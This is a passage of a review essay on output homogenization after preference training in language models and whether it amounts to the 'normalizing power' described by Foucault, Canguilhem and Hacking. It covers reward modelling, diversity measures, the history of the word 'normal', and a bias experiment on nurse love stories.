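# Output homogenization after preference training, and whether it is what critics mean by normalizing power

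## Preference training and the loss of variety

Preference training is a stage in building most AI assistants. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer then adjusts a language model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Models that have gone through this stage and those around it tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from, a change researchers call homogenization. Some philosophers and social theorists say that such training "normalizes", which may or may not refer to the same phenomenon. Deciding whether it does requires some understanding of how the training works and what it means for answers to vary.

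### From base model to assistant

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A base model is a language model trained only to do this, on a very large body of text.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, the law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and then stopped.

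Post-training is everything that a developer does to get from the first kind of behaviour to the second. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and collected example answers for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text the user gives the model). Training then raised the probability of each example answer, token by token, by reducing −log *p*(*y*\*|*x*), where *p*(*y*\*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer *y*\* given the prompt *x*.

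The model does best on this score by giving each answer to a prompt as often as it appears in the examples. If the examples contain only one answer, that means giving it every time. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to vary its answers as much as the examples do.

Preference training needs no example to copy. Its raw material is a judgment that one answer is better than another, and as Lambert points out, it therefore works on whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgments first go into a second model, the reward model, which learns to give any answer a single score. The usual way to fit the scores comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

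1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. If raters actually prefer A six times in ten, the reward model will score A about 0.4 higher than B, and the four judgments for B will affect the scores only by making that gap smaller.

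In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for the reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that the result reflected "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than human values in a broader sense.

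Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use the reward model. It trains on the same pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe it as a different route to the same objective.

Developers now often have a language model make the comparisons that human raters used to make. Many also add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, rather than on anyone's preference. A difference between a base model and a finished assistant may therefore come from any of several stages, of which preference training is only one.

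### How to measure variety

A model may well give two different answers to the same question because it defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each reply is a draw from that distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers can't list every possible answer, but they can sample the distribution by giving the model the same prompt many times. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt, with 500 prompts for most of their tasks.

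Measured variety also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. A low temperature makes any model look more uniform. To compare models fairly, Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for all of them, although the recommended value for their base model was 1.0.

Suppose, then, that someone asks a model whether a town should close its main street to cars, and draws these four (invented) answers:

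- A: "Yes. Pedestrians would be safer."
- B: "I would close it, since people on foot run less risk without traffic."
- C: "Yes. Shoppers linger on a street without cars, and the shops would gain."
- D: "No. Residents who cannot walk far need to drive to the shops."

How varied this sample is depends on whether we compare wording, meaning or stance. All four answers are worded differently. A and B mean the same thing, while C gives a new reason. A, B and C take one side, and only D takes the other.

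An "effective number" measures each of these. The measure comes from ecology. A forest with ten species, in which nearly every tree belongs to one of them, is hardly more diverse than a forest with one species, so ecologists take the share *p* of each species and compute exp(−Σ *p* log *p*), which gives the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Grouped by meaning, the sample above has three kinds of answer with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and its effective number is about 2.8. Grouped by stance, it has two kinds with shares of three quarters and one quarter, and its effective number is about 1.8.

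Two other samples are useful comparisons. The first consists of four rewordings of answer A. The second replaces answer D with another argument for closure: "Yes. The air would be cleaner."

| Effective number of answers, by | A, B, C and D | Four rewordings of A | A, B, C and "cleaner air" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wording | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| meaning | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| stance | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the wording varies freely but the meaning does not vary at all, so a count of distinct phrases would show no loss. The last column is perhaps more troubling, because the sample is exactly as varied as the original when measured by meaning, yet the only dissenting answer has disappeared.

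Real answers do not fall into neat kinds, so Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number to use the similarity between answers. They rate every pair of answers from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and put the ratings in a table. They then divide the table by the number of answers and compute its eigenvalues, which add up to one and replace the shares in the ecologists' formula. The score for *n* answers ranges from 1, when all are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of one half score about 1.8.

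An effective number also has an advantage over simply averaging the dissimilarity between pairs of answers. If the number of equally common and wholly distinct kinds of answer doubles from four to eight, the effective number doubles too, while the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.75 to about 0.88.

But what makes two answers similar? Friedman and Dieng leave that choice to the user, and most of the disagreement about variety enters here. Karouzos and colleagues made the choice in several ways at once:

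- For wording, they counted distinct runs of one to five tokens, with a correction for length, because longer answers contain more distinct runs by chance.
- For meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers such that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and averaged the distance between pairs. They computed the Vendi Score from the same lists, so the two figures will usually agree, and their agreement is no independent confirmation.
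- For logical conflict, they used a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically neutral, and above 1 when contradictions predominate.

The last of these comes closest to measuring stance, but not very close. Answers may contradict each other because the model gives both sides of a real dispute, or because it gets its facts wrong in a different way each time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore distinguish the statistical spread of a model's answers from the range of perspectives in them, and claim to measure only the spread. A measured loss of variety is always a loss in some particular respect, and whether it matters is a separate question. The base model that wandered from President Bush to gambling law would produce a very diverse sample, which is why Friedman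 and Dieng recommend using their score alongside a measure of quality.

### What "normalizing" could mean

Post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models in tasks from summarization to open-ended writing, a well-documented pattern that Karouzos and colleagues recount. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which aims to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. They worry that it also makes legitimate alternatives rare.

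Critics from the humanities and social sciences object to more than the loss of variety. In *The problem of alignment* (2024), Hristova, Magee and Soldatic describe alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, as "the superimposition of normative structure onto a statistical model". They find a concern with "how to normalise an errant technical object" in both philosophical and technical writing. Theodoros Kouros, in a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*, draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that language models normalize particular ways of knowing, speaking and reasoning. RLHF is central to that argument. Raters judge in particular circumstances that an answer is helpful or appropriate, and Kouros argues that training turns those judgments into a fixed standard for everyone.

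Engineers have measured how much variety models lose in alignment, but this doesn't settle whether alignment normalizes in the critics' sense, because "normal" can mean what is usual or what is right. Kabbach (2025) explains this distinction in *Normality and the Turing Test*, drawing on the philosopher Ian Hacking. A statistical norm is what is average or most common in some population, while a prescriptive norm is a standard of how things ought to be, whether or not anything meets it. Normalization can bring people or things toward either. A model that settles on the safety argument for closing the main street may have moved toward what most people think, toward what its developer approves of, or toward neither.

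Sameness alone does not establish that there is a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) insist on this point about machine-generated language in *Technohybridism*. A phrase that models repeat is a regularity, and it becomes a norm, if it ever does, through what people and institutions do with it.

Looking at the training data does not remove the ambiguity, because the raters' judgments can be read in more than one way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that the normative role of these judgments is rarely explicit. Raters may be extending the developer's view of what a good answer is, supplying evidence about some moral or social fact, or exercising an authority of their own. Their comparisons might look identical whether they are applying the developer's standard or standing in for the public. In the first case, the model moves toward a prescriptive norm, however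 few people outside the company share it. In the second, if the majority of raters prevails, scoring turns what is usual among them into the standard for what is right.

There are three main views of how the measured narrowing relates to the power critics describe. One is that the narrowing is normalizing power in measurable form, since training pulls answers toward a norm and the lost variety shows how strongly. Another, closer to Foucault's later account, is that normalizing power consists in setting up a prescribed model and judging cases by their fit to it, which does not require the cases to be alike. A more deflationary view is that the narrowing is a side effect of optimizing for a single score, whatever that score rewards.

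If critics mean the narrowing itself when they describe this power, a developer can answer them by restoring the lost variety. Restoring it would not answer them if the power lies in the prescribed model, because a thousand different replies can all conform to the same standard of what a reasonable reply looks like. If the narrowing is a by-product of the mathematics, a better training objective might remove it, but that would not settle who chose the score and on what authority.

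## How "normal" came to mean both average and correct

A doctor who calls a blood test normal may mean that most people get similar results, or that the patient has nothing to worry about. Often both are true, so nobody needs to ask which the doctor meant. Critics who speak of "normalizing" draw on a long argument about what happens when only one is true, and on two histories of the word in particular. Hacking's *The Taming of Chance* (1990) traces "normal" through nineteenth-century medicine, sociology and statistics. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who also had a medical degree, had approached the word from the patient's side in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943), and he added a political and industrial history in 1966. The two accounts differ over how old the idea is and why an average seems to have authority.

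### From sick bodies to sick societies

Hacking's chapter "The normal state" dates the present meaning of "normal" to the 1820s, though the word itself is older. It was then chiefly a medical term, paired with "pathological". Many earlier doctors had thought that disease differed in kind from health and had its own laws. The French physician François Broussais held that it differed only in degree, because diseases consist of too much or too little excitation in the body's tissues, "above or below the degree established as the norm".

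The philosopher Auguste Comte took up the principle in 1828 because it offered an alternative to experiments on living things, which are hard to interpret. The organs depend on one another, so any interference changes many of them at once. Illness usually alters a body more gradually, and recovery lets the observer check the result. If illness obeys the same laws as health, doctors can learn about the healthy body by studying the sick one.

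But they first have to know what the healthy state is, and Canguilhem complained that Comte never explained how to recognize it. Comte gave no medical examples, and it is hard to see how a hardened artery is a healthy artery with a little more or less of something. To say how far a body could vary and still be normal, Comte appealed to a "harmony" between the influences inside and outside it, which Canguilhem thought more aesthetic and moral than scientific.

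Comte then extended Broussais's principle to society, which he regarded as a more complicated organism, liable to worse disorders. A sociologist could learn about social order from revolutions, much as a doctor learns about health from illness. But a patient who recovers returns to an earlier state, whereas Comte's normal society had never existed. He believed that human thought passes from a theological stage through a metaphysical one to a scientific or "positive" one. Canguilhem, in the anthology *A Vital Rationalist*, observes that Comte treated this last stage as the normal state of the mind, although it came at the end of a long development and most people who had ever lived had not reached it.

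Hacking argues that the word "normal" acquired a tension here, between "the normal as existing average, and the normal as figure of perfection". Medicine had already used the word for both how bodies are and how they should be. Comte added the idea of progress, so that a state could be normal because people ought to be moving toward it.

### The average man

When astronomers measure a star's position many times, their results scatter around the true position in a bell-shaped curve, with small errors common and large ones rare. They take the average because the errors tend to cancel out. In the 1840s Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, applied the same curve to people.

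Quetelet's best-known example was a table of the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers. The average was a little under 40 inches, and measurements became less common the further they were from it in either direction. He asked readers to imagine an unpractised person measuring one soldier's chest thousands of times. The results would scatter in much the same way, so he concluded that the soldiers varied as if nature had been aiming at one model and missing it by different amounts.

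The two curves may be alike, but a reading of 43 inches means something different in each. If all the measurements are of one soldier with a 40-inch chest, 43 is a mistake because it differs from his actual size. If they are of thousands of soldiers, 43 may be an accurate measurement of one of them. Calling his extra three inches an error assumes that chests are meant to be 40 inches round, and nothing in the table supports that.

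Hacking writes that Quetelet "transformed the mean into a real quantity". Astronomers average their readings to estimate where a star is. The average of the soldiers' chest measurements need not match anybody's chest, but Quetelet treated it as a property of the population, which individuals express more or less well. He had very few examples of such curves. Once the average was treated this way, though, people could take a regularity in a table of figures for a law with causes behind it.

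Reward modeling relies on a similar assumption when it treats disagreement between raters as random variation. Some of the disagreement probably is random, but some arises because raters want different things, in which case their judgments don't vary around a single true score.

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, offered a reason for trusting what is usual. Hacking quotes the opening of Durkheim's first book, which proposes "to practise the science of morality" rather than extract a morality from science. In *The Rules of Sociological Method*, published in 1895, Durkheim called a social fact normal when it is general among societies of the same type at the same stage of development. He accepted that crime is therefore normal, since every society has some. He argued that forms of life would hardly have become so widespread if they were not, on the whole, advantageous. He made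 an exception for societies in transition, where a practice may survive from habit after the conditions that suited it have gone. This large exception makes frequency a fallible sign of health and leaves open what health is.

Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, looked at the same sort of curve but valued the people at one end of it. He wanted to improve the population through selective breeding, which meant moving it away from the average. When he found that the children of very tall parents tended to be closer to average height than their parents were, he called this "regression towards mediocrity". Quetelet saw an exceptionally tall man as a large deviation from the type, while Galton might see him as a promising father, and the curve itself gives no reason to prefer either view.

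People used the same word despite these disagreements, and Hacking thinks it was powerful because it let them move from what is to what ought to be without noticing. Suppose a health visitor reasons that most children of this age sleep about ten hours, so ten hours is normal. This child sleeps eight, which is not normal, so the parents should do something about it. The first "normal" refers to a statistical norm, but the advice follows only if the second refers to a prescriptive norm. The child may be perfectly well. Hacking adds that most of us would rather be normal than pathological, so we adjust ourselves to fit, which shifts the average.

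In *The Average Isn't Normal*, the historian Cowles and the philosopher and cognitive scientist Knobe review experiments in which people's sense of a normal amount of something, such as hours of television, depended on both what they thought was common and what they thought was good. Most people, it seems, have a single notion of the normal that combines the two, rather than simply confusing two clear ideas. Cowles and Knobe conclude that the scientist's average, which is relatively free of judgments about what is good, is what needs explaining.

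### Why health is not an average

Canguilhem began by asking whether the state doctors try to restore is normal because medicine aims at it, or whether medicine aims at it because the patient already regards it as normal. He chose the second answer. People look for help when they find that they can no longer live as they did. Medicine exists because of that experience, and its measurements take their meaning from it.

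The hardest case for him was diabetes, as the physiologist Claude Bernard had explained it. Everyone's blood contains sugar, but a diabetic's contains more, and above a certain level the kidneys pass the excess into the urine. The difference between health and disease does look like one of quantity here, and unlike Broussais and Comte, Bernard had experiments to support his view.

Canguilhem accepted the measurements but denied that they were enough to define disease. A laboratory can measure the sugar or calcium in a blood sample, but a result counts as too high only because such levels have accompanied illness in patients seen in clinics. In his later essay *The Normal and the Pathological*, a chapter of his 1952 book *Knowledge of Life*, he described diabetes as a disorder of nutrition as a whole, not just an excess of sugar, because many factors regulated by the hormonal system change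 together. Individual symptoms may differ from normal by degree while the organism as a whole behaves in a new way.

A second reason to distrust averages is that an unusual trait is not necessarily pathological. Black moths replaced grey ones of the same species in some industrial districts of England and Germany. According to Canguilhem, the black moths were more vigorous but easier for birds to see against tree bark, so they became common only after industry had reduced the number of birds. Biologists now attribute the change mainly to soot, which darkened the trees and hid the black moths. On either account, the first black moths were rare. If departing from the average were enough to make a creature pathological, they would have been diseased and their descendants healthy, even though both had the same wings.

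The average and the healthy can differ, but Canguilhem also argued that where they agree, it may be because people were already living by a norm, and the average records the result. One of his manuscripts discusses the psychologist Jean Piaget, who compared children's thinking with that of a rational, scientifically minded adult. Canguilhem remarked that if surveys showed most adults to be like this, it would be because compulsory schooling had made them so. His 1943 book argues similarly that the average length of life depends on hygiene and working conditions, and therefore partly reflects what a society has been prepared to do about them. Likewise, if recruiting officers turned small men away, the average chest size in Quetelet's table partly reflected what the officers wanted.

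The reversal matters when classifying the narrowing of a language model's answers. Evidence that a model favours the most common answer in some population would show movement toward a statistical norm. But a prescriptive norm could still be involved, because schools, editors or employers may have made that answer common.

### Vital normativity

Canguilhem's account of health as something other than an average starts from the claim that no living thing is indifferent to its conditions. Vissio (2020), in *Reasoning in Life*, quotes his line "Even for an amoeba, living means preference and exclusion." Falling is no better or worse for a stone than lying still, and no orbit is pathological. But an organism takes in some things, expels others and repairs damage, and in doing so it treats some states as better than others.

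Canguilhem used "normative" in its fullest sense for whatever establishes norms. Vital normativity is a living being's capacity not only to follow norms but to set new ones for itself when its conditions change. He described health as "a margin of tolerance for the inconstancies of the environment". A person with low blood pressure, for example, may live normally near sea level but be unable to live in high mountains. That person is worse off even if they never need to live there, because anyone might one day have to.

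This explains why illness can be so orderly. The sick still have norms, but these suit a smaller range of conditions. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, on whom Canguilhem relied heavily, described patients living in a "shrunken" environment, which they arrange to avoid demands they cannot meet. Someone with a weak heart who moves to a ground-floor flat and stops going out in cold weather may feel well all year. A record of that year would show great stability but not what the person has lost.

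Canguilhem's chapter "Disease, Cure, Health" describes animals from which the American physiologist Walter Cannon had removed part of the nervous system. They could no longer adjust properly to heat and cold, fight for food, or defend themselves, but they were normal in the laboratory, which protected them from sudden changes. The chapter also gives a test for comparing ways of living, by which one norm is superior to another when it allows everything the other allows and more.

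In the 1952 essay, Canguilhem concluded that a human being is truly healthy "only when he is capable of several norms". An average taken under present conditions cannot measure this capacity, since most of the conditions that would test it are absent. He was writing about living things, and the idea does not carry over to a language model merely because its answers vary. Variation among sixteen replies to one prompt does not show that the model can change the standard by which a reply is good.

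### From the carpenter's square to the bolt

In the pages he added in 1966, Canguilhem turns from the body to language, armies and factories. Michel Foucault drew on these pages for his own account of norms. They begin with the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square. In *What's In a Norm?*, a study of Foucault's debt to Canguilhem, Kelly (2019) notes that words descended from *norma* and from *regula*, a carpenter's ruler, meant more or less the same thing for centuries. Both tools keep edges straight, and both names came to mean rules in general.

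Canguilhem found a new sense of "norm" in seventeenth-century French grammar, where it came to mean a template rather than a rule. He contrasted the grammarians with King Francis I, who had ordered the courts to draw up their documents in French. A clerk either obeyed that order or did not. The grammarians, who wanted to standardize French usage, supplied a model of good French and defined mistakes by their divergence from it, so a writer could be closer to the model or further from it.

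The grammarians' work shows how a description of one group can serve as a prescriptive norm for everyone else. They took their model from the usage of cultivated, middle-class Parisians, and one of them, Claude Favre de Vaugelas, insisted that everyone must submit to usage. What was usual among a few people in the capital became correct for the whole country, at a time when the crown was centralizing its power and Cardinal Richelieu had just founded the Académie française.

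Material standards followed, as in an article on gun carriages in the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. The article, revised by the Royal Artillery Corps, described problems of confused effort, slow replacement of parts and needless expense. The remedy was to impose patterns and tables of dimensions so that separately made parts would fit together. Canguilhem pointed out that the article contains nearly every idea in a modern treatise on industrial standards, but not the word "norm". A form of the word did appear in the title of Austria's *Sanitäts-Normativ* of 1770, which collected forty regulations on medicine, pharmacy, the training of surgeons and the keeping of medical statistics.

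He dated the French word for "normal" to 1759 and the word for "normalized" to 1834. Between those dates, he argued, a rising class gained the power to decide what the social norms were, and came to see its own use of them as their natural function. This is normalization toward a prescriptive norm, which doesn't have to be based on an average.

Kelly explains from Canguilhem's text that a standard bolt is nevertheless very different from a standard person. The most important thing about a bolt size is that everyone agrees on it. Within practical limits the choice is arbitrary, and nobody expects to discover the right size by studying bolts. People who set norms for living things, however, usually presume that an optimal state exists and can be found. Manufacturers also apply a bolt's norm while making it, to material for which no shape is better than another, whereas a norm for people applies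 to organisms that already exist and may resist.

A conversational assistant falls somewhere between the two. Its developer makes it and could choose its tone as openly and arbitrarily as an engineer chooses a screw thread. But a developer who treats the raters' judgments as evidence of what a good answer is, one of the roles Coyne distinguished, claims to have found the standard rather than chosen it. The assistant's readers also had their own writing habits before it was built.

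### Which sense came first

Kelly thinks Hacking's account gets the order wrong. He argues that anyone who writes a history of statistics will tend to see normality as something that grew out of statistics. In a history of normality itself, statistics seems to come late, since statisticians adopted the word only near the end of the nineteenth century, for a curve that had existed under other names since the eighteenth. Hacking also credits Comte with inventing the idea of the normal as a perfect state, yet holds that Comte brought "normal" into sociology from medicine. Kelly replies that, if so, medicine must already have had that idea.

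The first criticism is partly unfair, because Hacking himself says that "normal" began in medicine, paired with "pathological". The second is not conclusive. Doctors think of health as something to preserve or recover, and Comte could have borrowed that idea and still been the first to make the normal a goal that nobody had yet reached. Kelly's appeal to Canguilhem's earlier examples is stronger, since a template for correct French was a standard of perfection well before Comte, whatever people called it.

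Much of the dispute goes away if we separate the word from the ideas. The word "normal" was medical before it was statistical. In the keyword essay *Normal*, Peter Cryle, a historian of the term, also finds it emerging in medical writing at the start of the nineteenth century. According to the publisher's description of Cryle and Stephens's *Normality* (2017), it entered everyday speech only in the middle of the twentieth century. The idea of a template is older than both the medical and the statistical use. The idea that an average is a target goes back at least to Quetelet, who did not need the word "normal" to hold it.

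The evidence suggests that "normal" already implied approval when statisticians adopted it, rather than starting as a neutral term to which people later attached their values. Kelly worries that the statistical use then made older, prescriptive norms seem mathematically objective. He wants to keep the two meanings apart, whereas Hacking treats the double meaning as part of what "normal" now is. Knowing which meaning came first can't resolve this disagreement. Kelly's reason for separating them is that a critic who accepts that every norm is also statistical can no longer object that the statistics disguise a prescriptive norm.

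### Where a norm gets its authority

Canguilhem criticized others for inferring what is good from what is common, but he seems to make a similar inference from what living things prefer to what is good for them. According to the philosopher Élodie Giroux, as reported in *Canguilhem et la norme comme occasion d'échec* on the French blog hypotyposes, Canguilhem defines a norm as what refers a fact to a value. A ball in the basket, for example, is a success only because players value scoring. This definition seems right, but it leaves open where the value comes from. If it comes from organisms' preferences, it is unclear why a preference should have any more authority than an average, since both are facts about organisms.

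Canguilhem considered a version of this objection in the 1952 essay, imagining a critic who called his notion of an inferior life purely subjective. He replied that the subjectivity was universal, and that an objective sign of this was that medicine exists wherever there are human beings. His reply weakens the charge that illness is a matter of personal taste, but it does not show why a universal preference should bind anyone.

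Canguilhem's better reply is to compare how wide a range of conditions each way of living can cope with. One way of living is superior to another if it copes with everything the other does and more, whether or not anybody currently likes it, and changing the conditions can reveal this. The man in the ground-floor flat may be content, but the first cold winter without heating will still show how narrow his norms were. This reply doesn't depend on a mysterious life force. Vissio argues that Canguilhem's vitalism is an attitude toward living beings, not a claim that they contain some special substance.

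Canguilhem recognized at least one limit of this test, which is that different situations may call for different but equally good norms. If each of two lives allows things the other does not, we cannot rank them by range alone. Most disputes about how people should speak, reason or argue are probably of this kind.

Canguilhem also refused to give social norms the authority of vital norms. A lizard's needs and norms are evident from how it lives in its habitat. A society is not an organism in that sense, and he thought that if even one member challenged its norms, they were not the norms of the whole. Social norms therefore depend on somebody's decision, even when they look natural. A critic who takes the word "normalizing" from Canguilhem has good reason to ask who decided what an assistant's answers should be like, but needs an argument from outside biology to show that the decision was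 wrong.

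## The view that narrowed output is normalizing power in measurable form

Canguilhem gave reasons to keep averages and norms apart, so anyone who treats a model's loss of variety as normalizing power has to show that the norm in "normalizing" is itself statistical. The philosopher Mader (2007) argued for this in *Foucault and Social Measure*, and again in her book *Sleights of Reason* (2011). She was writing about crime, disease and suicide rates, and other people have applied her argument to AI.

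### The norm as the middle of a curve

Mader relies most on a passage in the first volume of Foucault's *The History of Sexuality* (1976) that contrasts two ways of ruling. A sovereign rules by laws, backed by the sword, that divide obedient subjects from enemies. In Foucault's account, another kind of power, which he named biopower, developed from the seventeenth century to keep populations alive, healthy and useful. Biopower has to "qualify, measure, appraise, and hierarchize", and it "effects distributions around the norm" rather than dividing obedient subjects from enemies.

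Mader takes the last phrase to mean that Foucault's norm is, or derives from, the mean of a normal curve, which Quetelet took from astronomy and applied to measurements of soldiers' chests. She points out that the same book discusses birth and death rates, life expectancy and the frequency of illnesses. She also thinks the passage is evidence against reading Foucault's norm as Canguilhem's vital normativity, or as a rule that underlies the law. Kelly disagrees and takes the norm to be a model that people have to match.

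On Mader's reading, a law divides people who steal from people who don't, whereas a curve places both on a single scale of lawfulness, where they differ only by degree. The thief then looks correctable, and the honest person looks at risk of offending. The same scale can also connect schools, clinics and prisons, each of which deals with people on a different part of it.

Placing people on such a scale requires measuring them all. Foucault illustrated this with two medieval responses to disease. Towns expelled lepers as a mass and needed to know little about any one of them. In a plague, the authorities kept everyone inside, divided the town into sections and sent inspectors to record each resident's condition regularly. Foucault thought the plague method became the general one in the eighteenth century.

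Mader adds her own argument that turning a property into a rate changes what it describes. If 12 people in a town of 100,000 die by suicide in a year, that is a fact about those 12 people. The rate, 12 per 100,000, is a relation between two groups, the people who died and everyone who might have. Officials may then assign the rate to each living resident as a personal risk of 0.012%. Because the word "suicide" appears at every step, it is easy to miss that it first described particular people and now refers to a ratio applied to everyone.

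Mader calls this homogenization, but engineers use the word differently. In her sense, a statistician homogenizes people by making them comparable as quantities of one thing, even though they may still be spread across the whole scale.

Mader also admires Foucault for refusing to separate the descriptive norm from the prescriptive one. He described the norm as "a mixture of legality and nature, prescription and constitution", and she thinks this mixture gives the norm its force. If she is right, a critic who separates the two senses, as Kelly recommends, would misdescribe how norms operate. A developer also could not defend a model by saying it only reflects what is common, because a description of what is common already guides people.

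### Putting answers on one scale

The part of preference training that best fits Mader's account is the reward model. Suppose someone writes that their father has died. One reply consoles, another gives practical advice, a third asks what he was like. These differ in kind. Once the reward model has scored them, they differ only by more and less. (The raters' comparisons fix only the gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the scale says nothing about whether a condolence is better than a tax calculation.)

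All of this happens before the language model has lost any variety. Its answers may bunch together later, during reinforcement learning. On this view, the bunching is the visible effect of putting different answers on one scale, so measuring it is a way to measure the power. The idea is attractive because it would connect a social theory with something researchers can count.

Kouros's 2026 article in *AI & Society*, the original publication of the Foucauldian argument about RLHF and bias, focuses on what ranks highest on the scale. Kouros attributes bias to the institutions that develop and align models, not to a technical malfunction. Earlier systems, of the kind critics associate with surveillance, classified people, whereas language models affect discourse, including how explanations are structured and how problems are framed. For instance, if someone asks why they cannot find work, a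 well-rated reply might offer tips for a better CV. Each tip may be sound, but the reply treats unemployment as a problem with the applicant.

Kouros thinks that when RLHF turns raters' judgments into a standard, it produces "truth effects without corresponding truth procedures". In other words, an answer can gain the authority of a true one without anyone establishing that it is true.

The philosopher Hull (2024), in *LLM, Inc*, likewise finds an "implicit normativity" in language models, especially those trained with RLHF. Hull connects it with Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, that a piece of language must be repeatable and intelligible in indefinitely many other contexts. If all language depends on repetition, that further supports Liapis and Panagopoulos's point that a regularity is not yet a norm.

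Kouros and Hull both discuss preference training, but neither argument depends on a measured loss of variety, so a critic who wants a measurement of that loss has to find it in other work. Kouros wants to move the debate away from fairness metrics altogether.

### The default nurse

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) starts from queer theory, particularly Sara Ahmed's *Queer Phenomenology*, which describes how social norms turn people toward the same few paths and make others hard even to imagine. Rios-Sialer treats this pull as a statistic of all the responses a model might give to a prompt.

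To compute it, one first chooses the features that matter and scores each possible answer on each feature from 0 to 1. The average score on each feature, with every answer weighted by its probability, gives the model's default for that prompt. An answer's "deviance" is its distance from the default,

√( Σ (score − default)² / *n* ),

where the sum runs over the *n* features. Homogenization is then a collapse toward the default. The average deviance approaches zero, and so does its variance, while a few features come to account for nearly all the scores.

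The default depends on the choice of statistic. Suppose half of a model's answers are fully toxic, with a score of 1, and half are harmless, with a score of 0. The mean is 0.5, which describes none of them, while the mode, or most common value, would be 0 or 1. Rios-Sialer considers the mean, the mode and the median, and adopts the mean because it is easy to estimate and is connected to variance, which evaluators already measure. Rios-Sialer conjectures that the candidates usually correlate, because power shapes knowledge and knowledge shapes the training text, and several of them did correlate in the paper's experiment. But one experiment is weak evidence for a claim about power, and a critic who says that a model "imposes the norm" should be able to specify which of the three it imposes.

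For the experiment, Rios-Sialer asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very brief, realistic love story about a nurse. In one condition the model received only this request, and in another it also had to continue from the words "At the altar, the nurse and". Three more conditions extended that opening with "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Each condition produced 201 stories, 200 sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and one written by taking the likeliest token at every step. Three other models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was different-sex or same-sex. The figures below are averages of their verdicts.

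| Opening supplied | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| the same, plus "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| the same, plus "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| the same, plus "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

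By default, the model almost never wrote about a male nurse. It wrote about a woman in love with a man, and nearly always named her Sarah. (The two figures for the nurse's sex in the first row add up to only about three quarters, probably because the judges found no clear indication in many of the remaining stories.) The formula gives a deviance of about 0.14 for a story in this condition about a female nurse who marries a man, and about 0.93 for one about a male nurse who marries a man.

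"Her" left the default nearly unchanged, but "his" raised the same-sex score to 0.199, a large change that nobody had asked for. The word "partner" can't explain this, because it also follows "her", where the score was 0.007. Some stories also departed from the instruction. In one, Marcus marries Sarah after years of reheating her dinner when she comes home from work, and Sarah is the one with the early shifts and the uniforms.

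Rios-Sialer reports an average deviance of 0.319 with no opening, 0.035 after "her partner" and 0.622 after "his partner". These figures seem to be on the wrong scale, because given the averages in the first row, the formula cannot produce an average deviance above about 0.24. If the calculation left out the division by *n*, every figure would be twice as large as it should be, but the order of the conditions would not change.

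The experiment is decent evidence that this model had a default and that some departures from it were harder than others. It can't show whether preference training was the cause, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a finished assistant and there was no base model for comparison. Rios-Sialer puts the blame first on the training text, which under-represents some people, and on models' tendency to exaggerate whatever is common in it. The paper compares the stories with an estimate from US nursing data and finds too few male nurses and same-sex couples, but the estimate is an upper bound, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

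Post-training comes second in this account, and often works against tendencies the model learned from its training text. Rios-Sialer treats post-training as a whole and does not isolate the effect of preference judgments.

### From less spread to power

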